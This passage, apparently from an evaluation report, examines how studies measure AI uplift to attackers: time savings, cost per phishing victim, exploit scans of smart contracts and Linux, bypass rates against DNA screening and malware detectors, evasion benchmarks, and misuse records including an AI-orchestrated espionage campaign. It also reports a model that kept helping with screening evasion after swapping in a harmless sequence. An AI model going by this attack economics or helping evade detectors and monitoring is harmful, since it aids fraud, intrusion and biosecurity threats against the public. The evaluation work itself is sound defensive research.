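People who fail have no completion time to compare. If AI lets weaker participants finish, but slowly, the average time among those who finish can rise even though everyone has benefited. Hong and colleagues avoided this in their laboratory trial by counting people who never succeeded as unfinished for the whole period. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025), a trial with 162 people on defensive security tasks, instead estimates for some tasks how much longer the group without the agent would have needed to become as accurate as the group with it. This combines speed and accuracy in one figure, but it depends on an assumption about how much accuracy improves with extra time.

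### Studies that time people with and without AI

*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) timed 24 novices and 24 experts in reverse engineering. Each person worked on two programs of similar difficulty, with AI available for one, chosen at random. The researchers graded each person's written explanation and divided the score by the minutes taken. With AI, novices' score per minute rose by about 98 percent, to roughly the level of the experts. Experts showed no significant gain.

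This endpoint combines efficiency with skill uplift. A novice who scores 3 points in 60 minutes can double that rate by scoring 3 in 30 minutes, which saves time, or 6 in 60 minutes, which reflects a gain in understanding. Publishing score and time separately for people with and without AI would show which had changed. The study also used old models, with GPT-4o as the default, so its finding of no gain for experts may no longer hold.

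In the RAND trial, people who finished a challenge tended to be faster with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Aguirre and colleagues also found that safeguards slowed participants down. Of those whose requests a model refused, 40 percent needed at least three follow-up messages. A measured time saving therefore applies only to the safeguards in use during the trial.

A fixed time limit avoids missing completion times, because researchers can count how much each team finishes. In Hack The Box's three-day contest, teams with AI completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks as teams without it, and elite teams up to 4.1 times as many, according to IT Brief New Zealand. But Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that AI's advantage in solve rate was largest among lower-ranked teams. Which group seems to benefit most depends on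 whether researchers measure output or solve rate.

Other studies compare people with agents working alone. Doria and colleagues gave nine models the two programs that Basque and colleagues had used. Three of the models (GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3) understood both programs about as well as the ten best-performing people on each. These models took an average of 10.5 minutes on one program and 11.1 on the other, while the people took 75.0 and 46.6 minutes, so the agents were about seven and four times as fast. Some of those people may have had AI assistance, since every participant in the earlier study used it on one program. The comparison also covers only two small programs and leaves out the time a person would need to check the agents' reports.

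*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) made a more realistic comparison that included cost. Ten professionals and several AI agents searched for security flaws on a live university network of about 8,000 machines, with the university's permission. Two versions of the researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, cost $18.21 and $59 an hour in model charges. The average American penetration tester, who is paid to break into systems with permission, earns about $60 an hour. The $59 version came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals.

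Assuming each professional worked ten hours at $60 an hour, the published results give a rough cost per valid finding. The last column adds the cost of paying a person the same wage to watch the agent.

| | Valid findings in ten hours | Cost per valid finding | Cost with a human monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper agent | 6 | $30 | $130 |
| More expensive agent | 9 | $66 | $132 |
| Average professional | 6.9 | $87 | not needed |

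Both agents cost more than the professionals if the total includes paying someone to monitor them. Lin and colleagues had someone watching the agents at all times because a mistake could have damaged a working network. A company testing its own systems might need the same precaution, but a criminal who doesn't care about damage could do without it.

The table also gives every finding equal weight, although five of the cheaper agent's 11 reports were false and its findings were much less serious in total than the more expensive agent's. The professionals had at most ten hours, while a normal test lasts one or two weeks, and the top-ranked professional had done much of the initial research before receiving the test machine. IT staff also knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked. Lin and colleagues say the sample was too small for reliable statistical tests,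 so the cost advantage may not hold for other testers or networks.

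## Throughput and marginal cost per target

A cheaper attack adds scale only if the attacker uses the saving to reach more targets. Four quantities help to separate scale from efficiency:

- Fixed cost is what an attacker pays once to set up an operation, however many targets it reaches.
- Marginal cost per target is the cost of adding one more target after that.
- Attempts per day is the number of targets the operation attacks.
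- Successes per day is the number of those attacks that work.

Attempts are easy to count but are only a proxy for successes. A model that writes a million messages a day harms nobody if a filter deletes them all, and a list of software flaws does no damage until someone turns one into a working attack and uses it.

### A worked example

Suppose a handmade fraudulent message costs $10 in labor and works 2 percent of the time, so the sender spends an average of $500 per victim. An automated message that costs $0.10 and works 1 percent of the time lowers that average to $10. It works half as often, but the cost per victim is a fiftieth as much. Its success rate would have to fall to 0.02 percent before the cost per victim reached $500 again.

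The fixed cost determines how many victims it takes before automation is cheaper. If the tool costs $4,900 to build, ten victims cost $5,000 by either method, and each further victim costs $490 less with automation. Throughput depends on how many messages go out each day. A person who writes 40 messages a day gets 0.8 victims a day, while a tool that sends 10,000 gets 100.

Marginal cost also affects who is worth attacking. If the average victim loses $300, the fraudster loses $200 per victim with the handmade method and makes $290 with the automated one. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* applies this reasoning to skilled intrusions. A software company with 50 employees has been fairly safe from expert hackers because they are few and have richer targets, which Irregular calls "attacker scarcity". If models do the difficult steps cheaply, the small company becomes worth attacking too.

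Irregular argues that this doesn't require full autonomy, because speeding up the bottleneck steps is enough. The argument is more convincing for cost than for scale. If a person still has to direct each intrusion for a full working day, one operator can attack about 250 companies a year, however cheap the other steps become. Irregular gives no figures for cost per target. Its main example is an expert-level cryptography task that models can now solve, which is evidence about how difficult a task models can handle, not about how many targets an attacker could reach.

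### A phishing trial on human subjects

Spear phishing is fraud that uses messages tailored to the recipient. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues randomly assigned 101 volunteers, mostly from universities, to receive one of four kinds of email, and measured whether each recipient clicked a link.

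| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam (control) | 12 percent |
| Written by human experts | 54 percent |
| Researched and written by AI | 54 percent |
| The same, with a human checking and correcting | 56 percent |

The AI emails clearly did better than the spam. The evidence that they matched the experts' email is weaker because, with about 25 people per group, the true difference could be up to 28 percentage points in either direction. The volunteers were also expecting targeted marketing emails and had told the researchers their university and field, which made them easier to look up.

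Heiding and colleagues judged that 71 percent of the 2024 AI emails needed no changes, up from 25 percent of a 2023 set. The models they used, mainly GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so the click rates are historical. The cost analysis is still useful because few other trials have one.

The next table uses their figures, with labour at the average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour. The last row also uses their middle estimate that 2.35 percent of clicks lead to a payment.

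| | Human expert | Fully automated AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human time per email | 30 minutes | 1 minute |
| Other costs per email | $0.01 | $0.05 |
| Cost per target | $2.75 | $0.14 |
| Cost per click | $5.06 | $0.26 |
| Cost per paying victim | $216 | $11 |

Heiding and colleagues estimate the fixed cost of building the tool at $16,120, for 260 hours of an engineer's time. With an average payment of $136, an attacker would recover that cost after 10,213 targets. The break-even point falls to 2,859 targets if 7.9 percent of clicks lead to a payment and rises to 54,123 if 0.6 percent do. These two conversion rates and the one behind the 10,213 estimate all come from legitimate marketing, since no credible estimate exists for fraud, so the break-even point is very uncertain.

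The comparison also depends on a questionable charge for the experts' time. The cost analysis counts 30 minutes for each target, but the experts wrote one email and sent it to everyone in their group. Spreading that half hour over 25 targets lowers the cost to about $0.12 each, slightly less than the AI's $0.14. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an earlier study that Heiding also worked on, treated the cost of scaling an attack to 112 recipients as negligible. AI's cost advantage should therefore be largest when the targets have too little in common for one email to suit them all. Heiding and colleagues expect this with larger groups, but they did not test it.

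Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tested as a defence, flagged 97.25 percent of 363 phishing emails as suspicious. If a filter stopped that share of the AI emails, the cost per paying victim would rise from $11 to about $400, well above the $136 payment, and the campaign would lose money. Claude raised no false alarms, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 15 percent, which no email provider could accept.

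### Scanning smart contracts

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves money automatically. A flaw in one can let an attacker take the money directly, so researchers can run an attack on a simulated copy of the blockchain and measure the proceeds in dollars.

In a December 2025 study for Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues had AI agents scan 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. From more than nine million contracts, they had kept only those whose tokens had at least $1,000 available for trading. GPT-5 scanned each contract once and found two exploitable flaws in total.

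| Quantity | GPT-5's result |
|---|---|
| Total cost of the scan | $3,476 |
| Cost per contract scanned | $1.22 |
| Cost per working exploit | $1,738 |
| Revenue per exploit | $1,847 |
| Profit per exploit | $109 |

This is close to a full throughput study because it reports the number of targets, the cost of each, the number of successes and the value of each success. The profit is much less certain than the cost per scan because it depends on only two successes. The 95 percent confidence interval for the cost per exploit runs from roughly $480 to $14,000. The larger flaw was worth about $2,500, so if GPT-5 had missed the smaller one, the scan would have lost almost $1,000. The costs include only model use, not the work of building the agent and choosing the contracts.

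Xiao and colleagues expect costs to fall. Over four generations of Claude models, the median number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by 70 percent, and they infer that an attacker can get 3.4 times as many exploits for the same money. But most of the money in the scan went on contracts where the agent found nothing, and using fewer tokens on successful runs may not make the unsuccessful ones any cheaper. Better filtering of the contracts would reduce that cost more directly.

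The study also measured how much agents took from contracts that real attackers had already robbed. In one case that both agents solved, GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million because it looked for the same flaw in many other places. If the study had measured only success rate, the two agents would have scored the same on this case.

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, ran a newer version of this test with 12 contracts. Claude Mythos Preview took $35 million in simulation, about $15 million more than the next best model. This is strong evidence of progress, but it doesn't give a marginal cost per target, because the researchers chose contracts they knew to be vulnerable and so left out the cost of finding them among thousands of sound ones.

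### GPT-6 Cyber's discovery counts

In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting software flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. The company reported that the model had helped produce working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and had found 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), the October run cost $1,213,430 in model charges. Some agents listed possible flaws, others tried to reproduce them, and a third group wrote exploits that give an ordinary user full control of a Linux machine. The cost per result depends on whether an evaluator counts possible flaws, reproduced flaws or working exploits.

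| What is counted | Number | Total cost divided by number |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 2,308 | $526 |
| Flaws the agents reproduced | 1,724 | $704 |
| Working exploits | 1,169 | $1,038 |
| Different flaws with a working exploit | 948 | $1,280 |
| Those that were previously unknown | 588 | $2,064 |

The last count comes from *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* in The Indian Express. The run would look four times as productive if an announcement counted possible flaws instead of exploits for new flaws.

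According to Enter.co's *OpenAI: su IA encontró 948 exploits*, a July run with GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 exploits for $513,690, or about $3,100 each. The cost per exploit had fallen by almost 60 percent in three months, even though Linux developers had been strengthening the code in the meantime.

The speed is less clear because it depends on which period is counted. The agents took 12 hours to list the possible flaws and 30 hours to reproduce them, and the scan and manual analysis together took ten days. Dividing the 948 exploits by ten days gives 95 a day, while dividing them by 30 hours gives 758 a day. There is no figure for human labour, although security researchers review every exploit and patch before OpenAI reports it. If each review took an hour, one person would need about 24 working weeks to review all 948 exploits.

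An attacker could skip some of that review but would still have to check the agents' claims. In an early run, people found that 20 of 200 claimed exploits used a different flaw from the assigned one. That wouldn't matter to an intruder who only wants control of a machine, but it would inflate a count of separate flaws.

The run attacked one operating system, not 948 victims, so none of these figures is a marginal cost per target. An intruder needs only one working exploit to take over a vulnerable machine, but Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026) notes that these exploits require an existing account on it. For a criminal, the $1,280 would be a fixed cost. Spread over 1,000 machines, it comes to $1.28 each, plus the cost of initial access to each one, which the run did not measure.

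The Firefox count supports even fewer conclusions, because Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* gives no cost or time for the 81 flaws and no number of working exploits. The missing exploit count matters because, in earlier work on Firefox with a Claude model, Anthropic found that discovering flaws cost about a tenth as much as exploiting them. The few exploits Claude wrote worked only in a test version of the browser without the sandbox that normally limits the damage from such flaws.

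### What limits scale outside the test

Attackers compete for the same targets. Four days after the agents found the smaller of the two smart-contract flaws, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000, and a well-meaning hacker rescued the money exposed by the larger one. If two attackers had each paid $3,476 to scan the same contracts and split the proceeds, each would have lost about $1,600. Even a single attacker would soon run out of good targets. The scan had already covered every contract that passed the filters, so spending ten times as much would have meant rescanning them or moving on to less valuable ones.

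Defenders can also learn of a flaw or an attack and act to stop it. By the end of OpenAI's ten-day analysis, Linux developers had already fixed 61 of the 948 flaws and were preparing patches for another 43, while 299 were under public discussion. Linux creator Linus Torvalds wrote in November that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true", according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*. But a fix protects only the machines that install it, so an exploit can keep working for years on machines that haven't. A recipient who reports a phishing message can get it blocked for everyone else, which makes a large campaign of similar messages easier to stop than a small one.

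Attackers may also get successes faster than they can turn them into money. At one minute per email, a person in the phishing cost model could send 480 emails in an eight-hour day and get about 258 clicks. If following up each click took ten minutes, one day's clicks would take 43 hours. Heiding and colleagues leave this time out of the model and acknowledge that they have probably overestimated the profits.

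Selling exploits has a similar limit, because a buyer offered hundreds would probably pay much less for each. OpenAI valued its 948 exploits at between $18.9 million and $66.3 million by multiplying that number by $20,000 and $70,000, the amounts two hacking contests have paid for one. But Google's reward programme for Linux exploits had accepted only 26 of this kind in 2026.

A provider can also ban an attacker's account. In the worked example, suppose each account lasts 500 messages and a new one costs $20. This adds $0.04 to the cost of each message and raises the cost per victim only from $10 to $14. But if the attacker can open just five accounts a day, they can send 2,500 messages a day instead of 10,000, and victims fall from 100 a day to 25. Bans therefore limit throughput more than they raise cost. An attacker who runs an open-weight model avoids these bans, though email providers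 and banks can still close their accounts.

### What a throughput test should report

A throughput test should report how many runs the operation can sustain in parallel, how long each one takes and how much human attention each one needs. If every run needs ten minutes of a person's time, one operator can manage 48 in an eight-hour day, even with enough computing power for thousands. In the university network test, someone watched the agents at all times, so the study could not show how many agents one person could run.

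Evaluators also need to measure success at several volumes, because the best targets run out and defenders notice large campaigns. Suppose each message costs $0.10 and the success rate falls as the campaign grows:

| Messages per day | Success rate | Victims per day | Average cost per victim | Cost of each extra victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 percent | 1 | $10 | not applicable |
| 1,000 | 0.8 percent | 8 | $12.50 | $13 |
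| 10,000 | 0.2 percent | 20 | $50 | $75 |

Going from 1,000 to 10,000 messages costs another $900 and brings in only 12 more victims, so each extra victim costs $75. If a victim were worth $60 to the attacker, the largest campaign would still make money overall, but the attacker would earn more by stopping at 1,000. Extrapolating from a test at 100 messages would hide this drop in returns and give 100 victims a day at the highest volume, five times too many.

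Researchers could measure the decline safely with consenting employees of one large organisation. They would send harmless test messages to randomly chosen groups of 25, 250 and 2,500 people at separate times, and let recipients warn each other and the security team respond as usual. Heiding and colleagues want to run trials orders of magnitude larger than theirs and to study what happens after a click, but even a trial that large would miss much of the decline if the participants didn't know each other and no security team was watching.

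## Detector tests for DNA synthesis screening and malware

Phishing filters, antivirus programs, and DNA manufacturers' screening of customer orders are among the automatic checks that can stop an attack. To test whether AI helps attackers get past such checks, evaluators measure the bypass rate, which is the share of harmful items that a detector fails to flag at a stated setting. The bypass rate is the evasion term in the risk equation.

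To interpret a bypass rate, readers need three other pieces of information. The first is which version of the detector the evaluators used, and at what setting. The second is the false-alarm rate, because a detector that flags everything has a bypass rate of zero but is useless. The third is evidence that the items still work after the changes that got them past the detector.

### Undetected and still working

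The endpoint that matters for harm is the share of AI-rewritten malware that is both undetected and functional. Suppose an AI model rewrites a malicious program 1,000 times and an antivirus program misses 400 of the versions, a bypass rate of 40 percent. If only 5 percent of those 400 still run as intended, the attacker has 20 usable programs, or 2 percent of the total.

Evaluators have to test the same items for both detector evasion and function. In this example, 40 percent of the 1,000 versions evade the detector and 20 percent work. Multiplying these rates predicts 80 usable programs, four times the actual number. The multiplication fails because heavy changes tend both to get a program past the detector and to break it, so the detector catches most of the working versions.

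False alarms can matter just as much. In an unreviewed hackathon paper, Kumar and Akhil C (2026) compared a standard sequence-search program with SynthGuard, a DNA screener they built. The first two rows of the table give their results on 2,214 test sequences. The last two apply those rates to a hypothetical company that receives 10,000 orders, ten of them hazardous.

| | Sequence search | SynthGuard |
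|---|---|---|
| Hazardous sequences missed (bypass rate) | 0.6 percent | 11.5 percent |
| Harmless sequences flagged (false-alarm rate) | 94.3 percent | 8.0 percent |
| Hazardous orders caught, out of ten | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| Harmless orders flagged | 9,421 | 799 |

SynthGuard's bypass rate is about 19 times that of the sequence search, but the search raises far more alarms. If staff needed ten minutes to check each flagged order, they would spend almost 1,600 hours on the search's alarms and about 135 on SynthGuard's. No company would run the search at that setting, so its low bypass rate is weak evidence of how well it would protect in practice. Ordinary orders may also set off fewer false alarms than the test sequences did, if the test included many harmless sequences that resemble hazardous ones.

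Kumar and Akhil C also report an AUROC of 0.968 for SynthGuard. This is the chance that the screener rates a randomly chosen hazardous sequence as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors across all their settings, but an attacker faces only the setting the company uses, and AUROC does not give the bypass rate at that setting.

### What DNA screening can and cannot stop

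A laboratory that needs a gene usually sends the sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* calls this step a "key choke point" because it turns a digital design into physical material. Companies use software to compare each order with known hazardous sequences, and staff can then check suspicious orders and the customers who placed them.

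The US standards agency NIST has made a benchmark of 200-letter DNA sequences that companies can use to test their baseline screening. Engineered sequences are a harder test because they can differ a good deal from the natural ones and still encode proteins that do the same thing. *The Paraphrase Project*, a web page by the Microsoft scientist Eric Horvitz, notes that screening methods are not necessarily designed to detect them.

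A synthesis company's bypass rate does not apply to people who already own the equipment to turn a design into a protein themselves. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) describes this case. A 2023 US executive order encouraged the makers of such equipment to screen their customers.

### The *Science* study of AI-designed proteins

The best-known test of AI against DNA screening began with a small trial. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that Horvitz, his colleague Bruce Wittmann and the Nobel laureate David Baker used AI to design alternative sequences for the toxin ricin while preparing for a workshop in October 2023. They sent the sequences to four DNA synthesis companies, and virtually all the sequences passed screening. A US National Security Council official who saw the results told them they "probably don't want to distribute" the paper.

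The full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), appeared in *Science* two years later. Wittmann and colleagues used AI software to design variants of proteins of concern and tested whether synthesis companies' screening tools would flag them. The tools failed to flag thousands of variants. The team then worked with the industry to update the tools and tested them again. According to GlobalSpec, the updated tools caught 97 percent of the most dangerous sequences.

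The team used computer predictions of which variants were likelier to behave like the natural protein, but did not make the proteins to check. Their claim of greatly improved detection applies to those likelier variants. This is sensible because a variant that does nothing is no threat and flagging it might only add to the false alarms, but it makes the detection rate depend on the predictions.

In a hypothetical example, software predicts that 100 of 1,000 variants will work, and a screener catches 97 of those and 500 of the other 900. The screener has missed 3 percent of the variants predicted to work and 40 percent of all variants. If the predictions are right, at most three working variants got through. If 2 percent of the other 400 missed variants also work, the 3 percent figure leaves out another eight that got through. The figure could also overstate the risk, because some of the three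 might not work.

Researchers can check such predictions without making anything dangerous. They could design variants of harmless proteins in the same way, make them in a laboratory and measure what share of those predicted to work actually do. The share might differ for hazardous proteins, which may tolerate changes better or worse. Producing a protein that works in a test tube is also only one of the steps needed to make a weapon.

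The 3 percent figure is also not an attacker's chance of success. Suppose 5 percent of the variants that pass screening produce a working protein. Before the update, if every variant passed, an attacker would need 59 orders for a 95 percent chance of at least one working protein. After it, they would need about 2,000, and a customer who placed that many unusual orders would be conspicuous. If the failures are independent, the update therefore protects much more than the remaining gap might suggest. If an attacker could learn which kinds of variant the screener misses, they would need far fewer orders.

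The attacker can also choose the company. If four companies each missed 3 percent of variants independently, a given variant would get past at least one of them 11.5 percent of the time. If they all used the same software, the figure would stay at 3 percent. But a single company that had not installed the update could let nearly everything through, and an average across companies would not show this, so evaluators should also report the worst result.

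Even a perfect update would not cover hazards that no one has identified. In a comment published by the Science Media Centre, an expert points out that the software screens for known proteins of concern, and that predicting which future synthetic proteins will be dangerous remains a significant challenge. Nobody can measure a bypass rate for unidentified hazards, because there is no list of items to test.

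### What SecureBio's screening score counts

SecureBio tests AI agents on this problem directly with a benchmark called Advanced Screening Evasion. GPT-6.2 Astra's 69.8 percent with safeguards off comes from this benchmark, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 72.8 percent. These scores are not bypass rates, so they do not mean that about 70 percent of the agents' sequences passed screening.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), SecureBio grades each answer on the quality of the evasion strategy and on whether the submitted sequences get past screening. If the two criteria counted equally, an agent could score 70 percent with full marks for strategy and 40 percent for evasion, or the reverse. The first agent would have a good plan that usually fails, while the second would often pass the detector with a plan of little practical use.

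The same system card reports that GPT-6 Astra gave the first answer SecureBio had seen that earned full credit on both criteria. GPT-5.6 Sol had already scored 72.6 percent with its safeguards off, so a model could reach that score without any full-credit answers. SecureBio's experts had doubts about the efficiency and reliability of GPT-6 Astra's full-credit answer, so it was uncertain whether it was feasible in practice.

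GPT-5.6 Sol's result suggests why strategy needs its own criterion. SecureBio found that the model reliably identified a method that got past one commercial screening algorithm on the large majority of attempts. But the method was already known and would be inconvenient for a malicious actor, so a simple bypass rate would have been high and would have exaggerated what the model added.

These scores are therefore best read as a measure of how well an agent plans and carries out a computer task. They don't show that anyone could turn the answer into a working product, or how agents would do against the other screening algorithms used in the industry. The three-point difference between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra is too small to show that the newer model is less capable, unless repeated runs vary by much less than that.

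Refusals also complicate the scoring. On Screening Evasion, an earlier task in SecureBio's *ABC-Bench*, GPT-5.5 fully or partly refused 23 percent of requests. According to SecureBio, the model still typically submitted a partly correct answer when it refused. Both the average that counts refusals as zero and the refusal-corrected average leave out the help in those partial answers.

With its external filters off, GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes replaced the hazardous sequence with a harmless one and then continued to help with the evasion. SecureBio warns that this help could still transfer to a hazardous sequence. An evaluator who counted only hazardous sequences that passed screening would score such a run as zero.

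### Malware and the difference between a scan and an operation

For malware, "undetected" can mean several things. An antivirus scan inspects a file, often before it runs. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software monitors what programs do and alerts security staff to suspicious behaviour. A program can pass the scan and still set off an alarm when it tries to copy passwords or contact another machine.

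Suppose a program passes the file scan 90 percent of the time, and the intruder then has to take 20 actions that each have a 5 percent chance of causing an alert. The chance of finishing all 20 without an alert is 36 percent, so the overall chance of staying undetected is 32 percent. Reducing the risk per action from 5 to 1 percent would raise the overall chance to 74 percent, while always passing the file scan would raise it only to 36 percent. A study that tests only files would therefore miss most of the difference between a careful intruder and a clumsy one.

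Irregular's evasion challenges test a model's ability to bypass "detection, monitoring, and defensive controls", which is broader than evading a file scan. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 49 percent on average, and Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of that model concluded that this limits its use in real operations where avoiding discovery is critical. Evasion scores were already flat before GPT-5.6 Sol. The table combines figures from Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.3-Codex with those for three later models.

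| Model | Simulated network attacks | Finding and exploiting flaws | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86 percent | 72 percent | 53 percent |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 88 percent | 73 percent | 48 percent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 percent | 85 percent | 51 percent |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 percent | 100 percent | 52 percent |

A few very hard challenges may partly explain why GPT-6 Astra averaged only 52 percent on evasion. It solved 20 of the suite's 22 challenges at least once. The two it never solved must have been about evasion, since it averaged 100 percent in the other two categories. If there were only five evasion challenges, for example, it would have had to solve the other three 87 percent of the time to average 52 percent. Scores for each challenge would show whether models are mediocre at evasion generally or very good at some kinds and unable to do others.

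In its account of GPT-6 Astra's results, Irregular does not name the detectors or give their settings or false-alarm rates. These percentages are useful for comparing models, but none is a bypass rate for a particular product, so a company cannot use them to estimate how often its own antivirus software would miss an attack. Evaluators could provide that estimate by running AI-written and human-written programs through the same named products, on isolated machines, and confirming that each program still works.

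### OpenAI's endpoint-detection scenario

OpenAI has tested evasion as part of a longer attack. One of the 15 scenarios in its cyber range is called EDR Evasion. According to the GPT-5.4 Thinking system card, the agent has to break into a network service, move to another machine, find the network's detection rules there and use them to avoid the defences. If the agent sets off too many defences at once, the network temporarily locks it out.

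OpenAI gives each model 16 trials and counts the scenario as passed if at least one succeeds. GPT-5.2-Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Thinking all failed it. A model that fails all 16 trials could still have a true success rate of up to about 17 percent. These results predate GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's list of cyber tests for that model does not include the cyber range, so its system card does not show whether a much stronger model would pass.

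A pass would also be hard to interpret, since it could mean anything from one success in 16 trials to 16. A model that succeeds in 4 percent of trials has a 48 percent chance of passing. This may explain why GPT-5.3-Codex passed a similar scenario about evading a firewall and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking failed it. An intruder whom the defenders have noticed usually can't retry, so the share of trials that succeed is a more informative measure of evasion.

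The EDR Evasion scenario also tests several skills together, so an agent that cannot break into the first service fails before reaching the detection software. To measure evasion separately, OpenAI would need to report how many trials reached the evasion step and what share of those succeeded. The combined pass rate is an even less specific measure of evasion, because GPT-5.3-Codex passed 80 percent of the scenarios while failing this one.

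OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) acknowledges that its range does not yet represent hardened targets, whose defences and monitoring could detect and disrupt a model. It also says the range has less noise than a real network, meaning fewer irrelevant details left by everyday use, so the best attack path is easier to find. But noise might help an attacker evade detection, because ordinary activity provides cover and a security team that receives hundreds of false alarms a day may overlook a real one.

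OpenAI also measures how often a model exploits a website flaw on the first try, partly because some defences look for large numbers of attempts. An attacker who succeeds 10 percent of the time fails nine times for every success, on average, while one who succeeds 90 percent of the time fails about once for every nine successes. If each failure might trigger an alert, better reliability makes the attacker harder to notice, even if the model has learned nothing about detectors.

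A test of a full operation needs defenders who can respond, and Zero Energy had none. Evaluators could then record whether each run reached its goal without an alert, reached it after an alert but before anyone intervened, or failed because the defenders stopped it. The network should carry normal user activity too, so evaluators can count how many innocent users the defenders disturb.

### Why bypass rates go out of date

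A bypass rate applies only to the items tested and the version of the detector used, and the detector's makers can change the rate by updating it. In the DNA studies, screening missed virtually all of the ricin variants before an update and caught 97 percent of the most dangerous sequences in a later trial. The two trials used different sets of sequences, so these figures do not measure the effect of the update exactly, but the first result is now badly out of date as an estimate of the current risk.

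The second result will also go out of date. An update may work well on the items its makers have studied and poorly on items designed later. After an update, evaluators therefore need to run the old items again to see whether it fixed the known weakness, and run newly made items to see whether attackers could find another one. The table gives an invented example of a full report, starting from the 40 percent bypass rate used earlier.

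| What to report | AI-made items | Handmade items |
|---|---|---|
| Undetected by version 4.2 at its default setting, 3 March | 40 percent | 30 percent |
| Undetected and working, same version | 2 percent | 1 percent |
| The same items against version 4.3, 10 March: undetected and working | 0.1 percent | 0.1 percent |
| New items against version 4.3, 17 March: undetected and working | 1.5 percent | 0.8 percent |
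| False alarms on 20,000 harmless files, both versions | 0.5 percent | 0.5 percent |

AI doubles the share of items that are undetected and still work, although it raises the bypass rate by only a third, from 30 to 40 percent. The update almost eliminates such items from the old set, and its makers could truthfully announce a 95 percent reduction for the AI-made ones. Against new items, the reduction is only 25 percent. The false-alarm rate stayed the same, so the improvement did not come simply from flagging more of everything.

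AI could also help attackers by producing new items faster than defenders can update their detectors, even if the bypass rate of each new batch never rises. An attacker who makes and uses a new item on the same day faces the old detector, while one who needs a month may face several updates. To measure this, evaluators would have to record how long each item stays undetected as well as whether it passes on the first day.

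## What recorded misuse shows

Records of real misuse describe actual attackers, the victims they chose and the defences they met, all of which evaluators decide for themselves in a test. The records also show what attackers want from AI, which may differ from what evaluators test.

Evidence of misuse is split between developers and victims. A developer can read the prompts on its own platform but can rarely see inside a victim's network. The victim can see what happened to its systems, but may have to infer that the attacker used AI because it can't see the prompts.

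### How cases get into the records

The public learns of a case only if someone detects it and chooses to publish it. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a model, of whom 100 run automated attacks and 900 occasionally ask for advice. If the developer catches half of the attackers and 2 percent of the advice-seekers, it will find 50 attackers and 18 advice-seekers. Automated attacks then make up 74 percent of known cases but only 10 percent of all cases.

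Publication also biases the record toward notable cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and states that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses a larger dataset of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity over one year, chosen because they had enough detail to classify. Of these, 84 percent used AI to help evade defences and 69 percent to develop malware or other capabilities, but only 6.5 percent used it to move through a network they had already entered. AISI's range The Last Ones starts after the intruder has gained access, so it tests a part of the attack for which few of these accounts used AI.

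The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. For better detection alone to explain the rise, Anthropic would have had to become about 2.5 times better at catching the riskier accounts relative to the others. That improvement would be large but not implausible, since the company was building new detectors aimed at the most serious cases.

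The rating also does not estimate harm. It adds up scores for the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact, whereas the risk equation multiplies its terms. Guru and colleagues chose addition so that working malware with no known victim would still score highly. The scores help investigators decide what to look at first, but Guru and colleagues say they do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

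Records of misuse also lack a comparison group. Heiding and colleagues could randomly assign phishing emails to volunteers, but nobody can assign criminals to work without AI. One case in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) happens to come close to such a comparison. In October 2024, automated checks banned two of four accounts that a North Korean group had just opened, and the group abandoned the other two without sending a prompt. According to outside research that Anthropic cites, the campaign went on to compromise more than 140 victims, evidently without those accounts, although the group may have used another company's model.

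### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, while several copies of Claude Code did most of the technical work. The table separates what Anthropic observed from what it estimated, as reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

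| Quantity | Reported value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations targeted | Roughly 30 | Observed activity |
| Successful intrusions | "A handful" | Confirmed by Anthropic's investigation |
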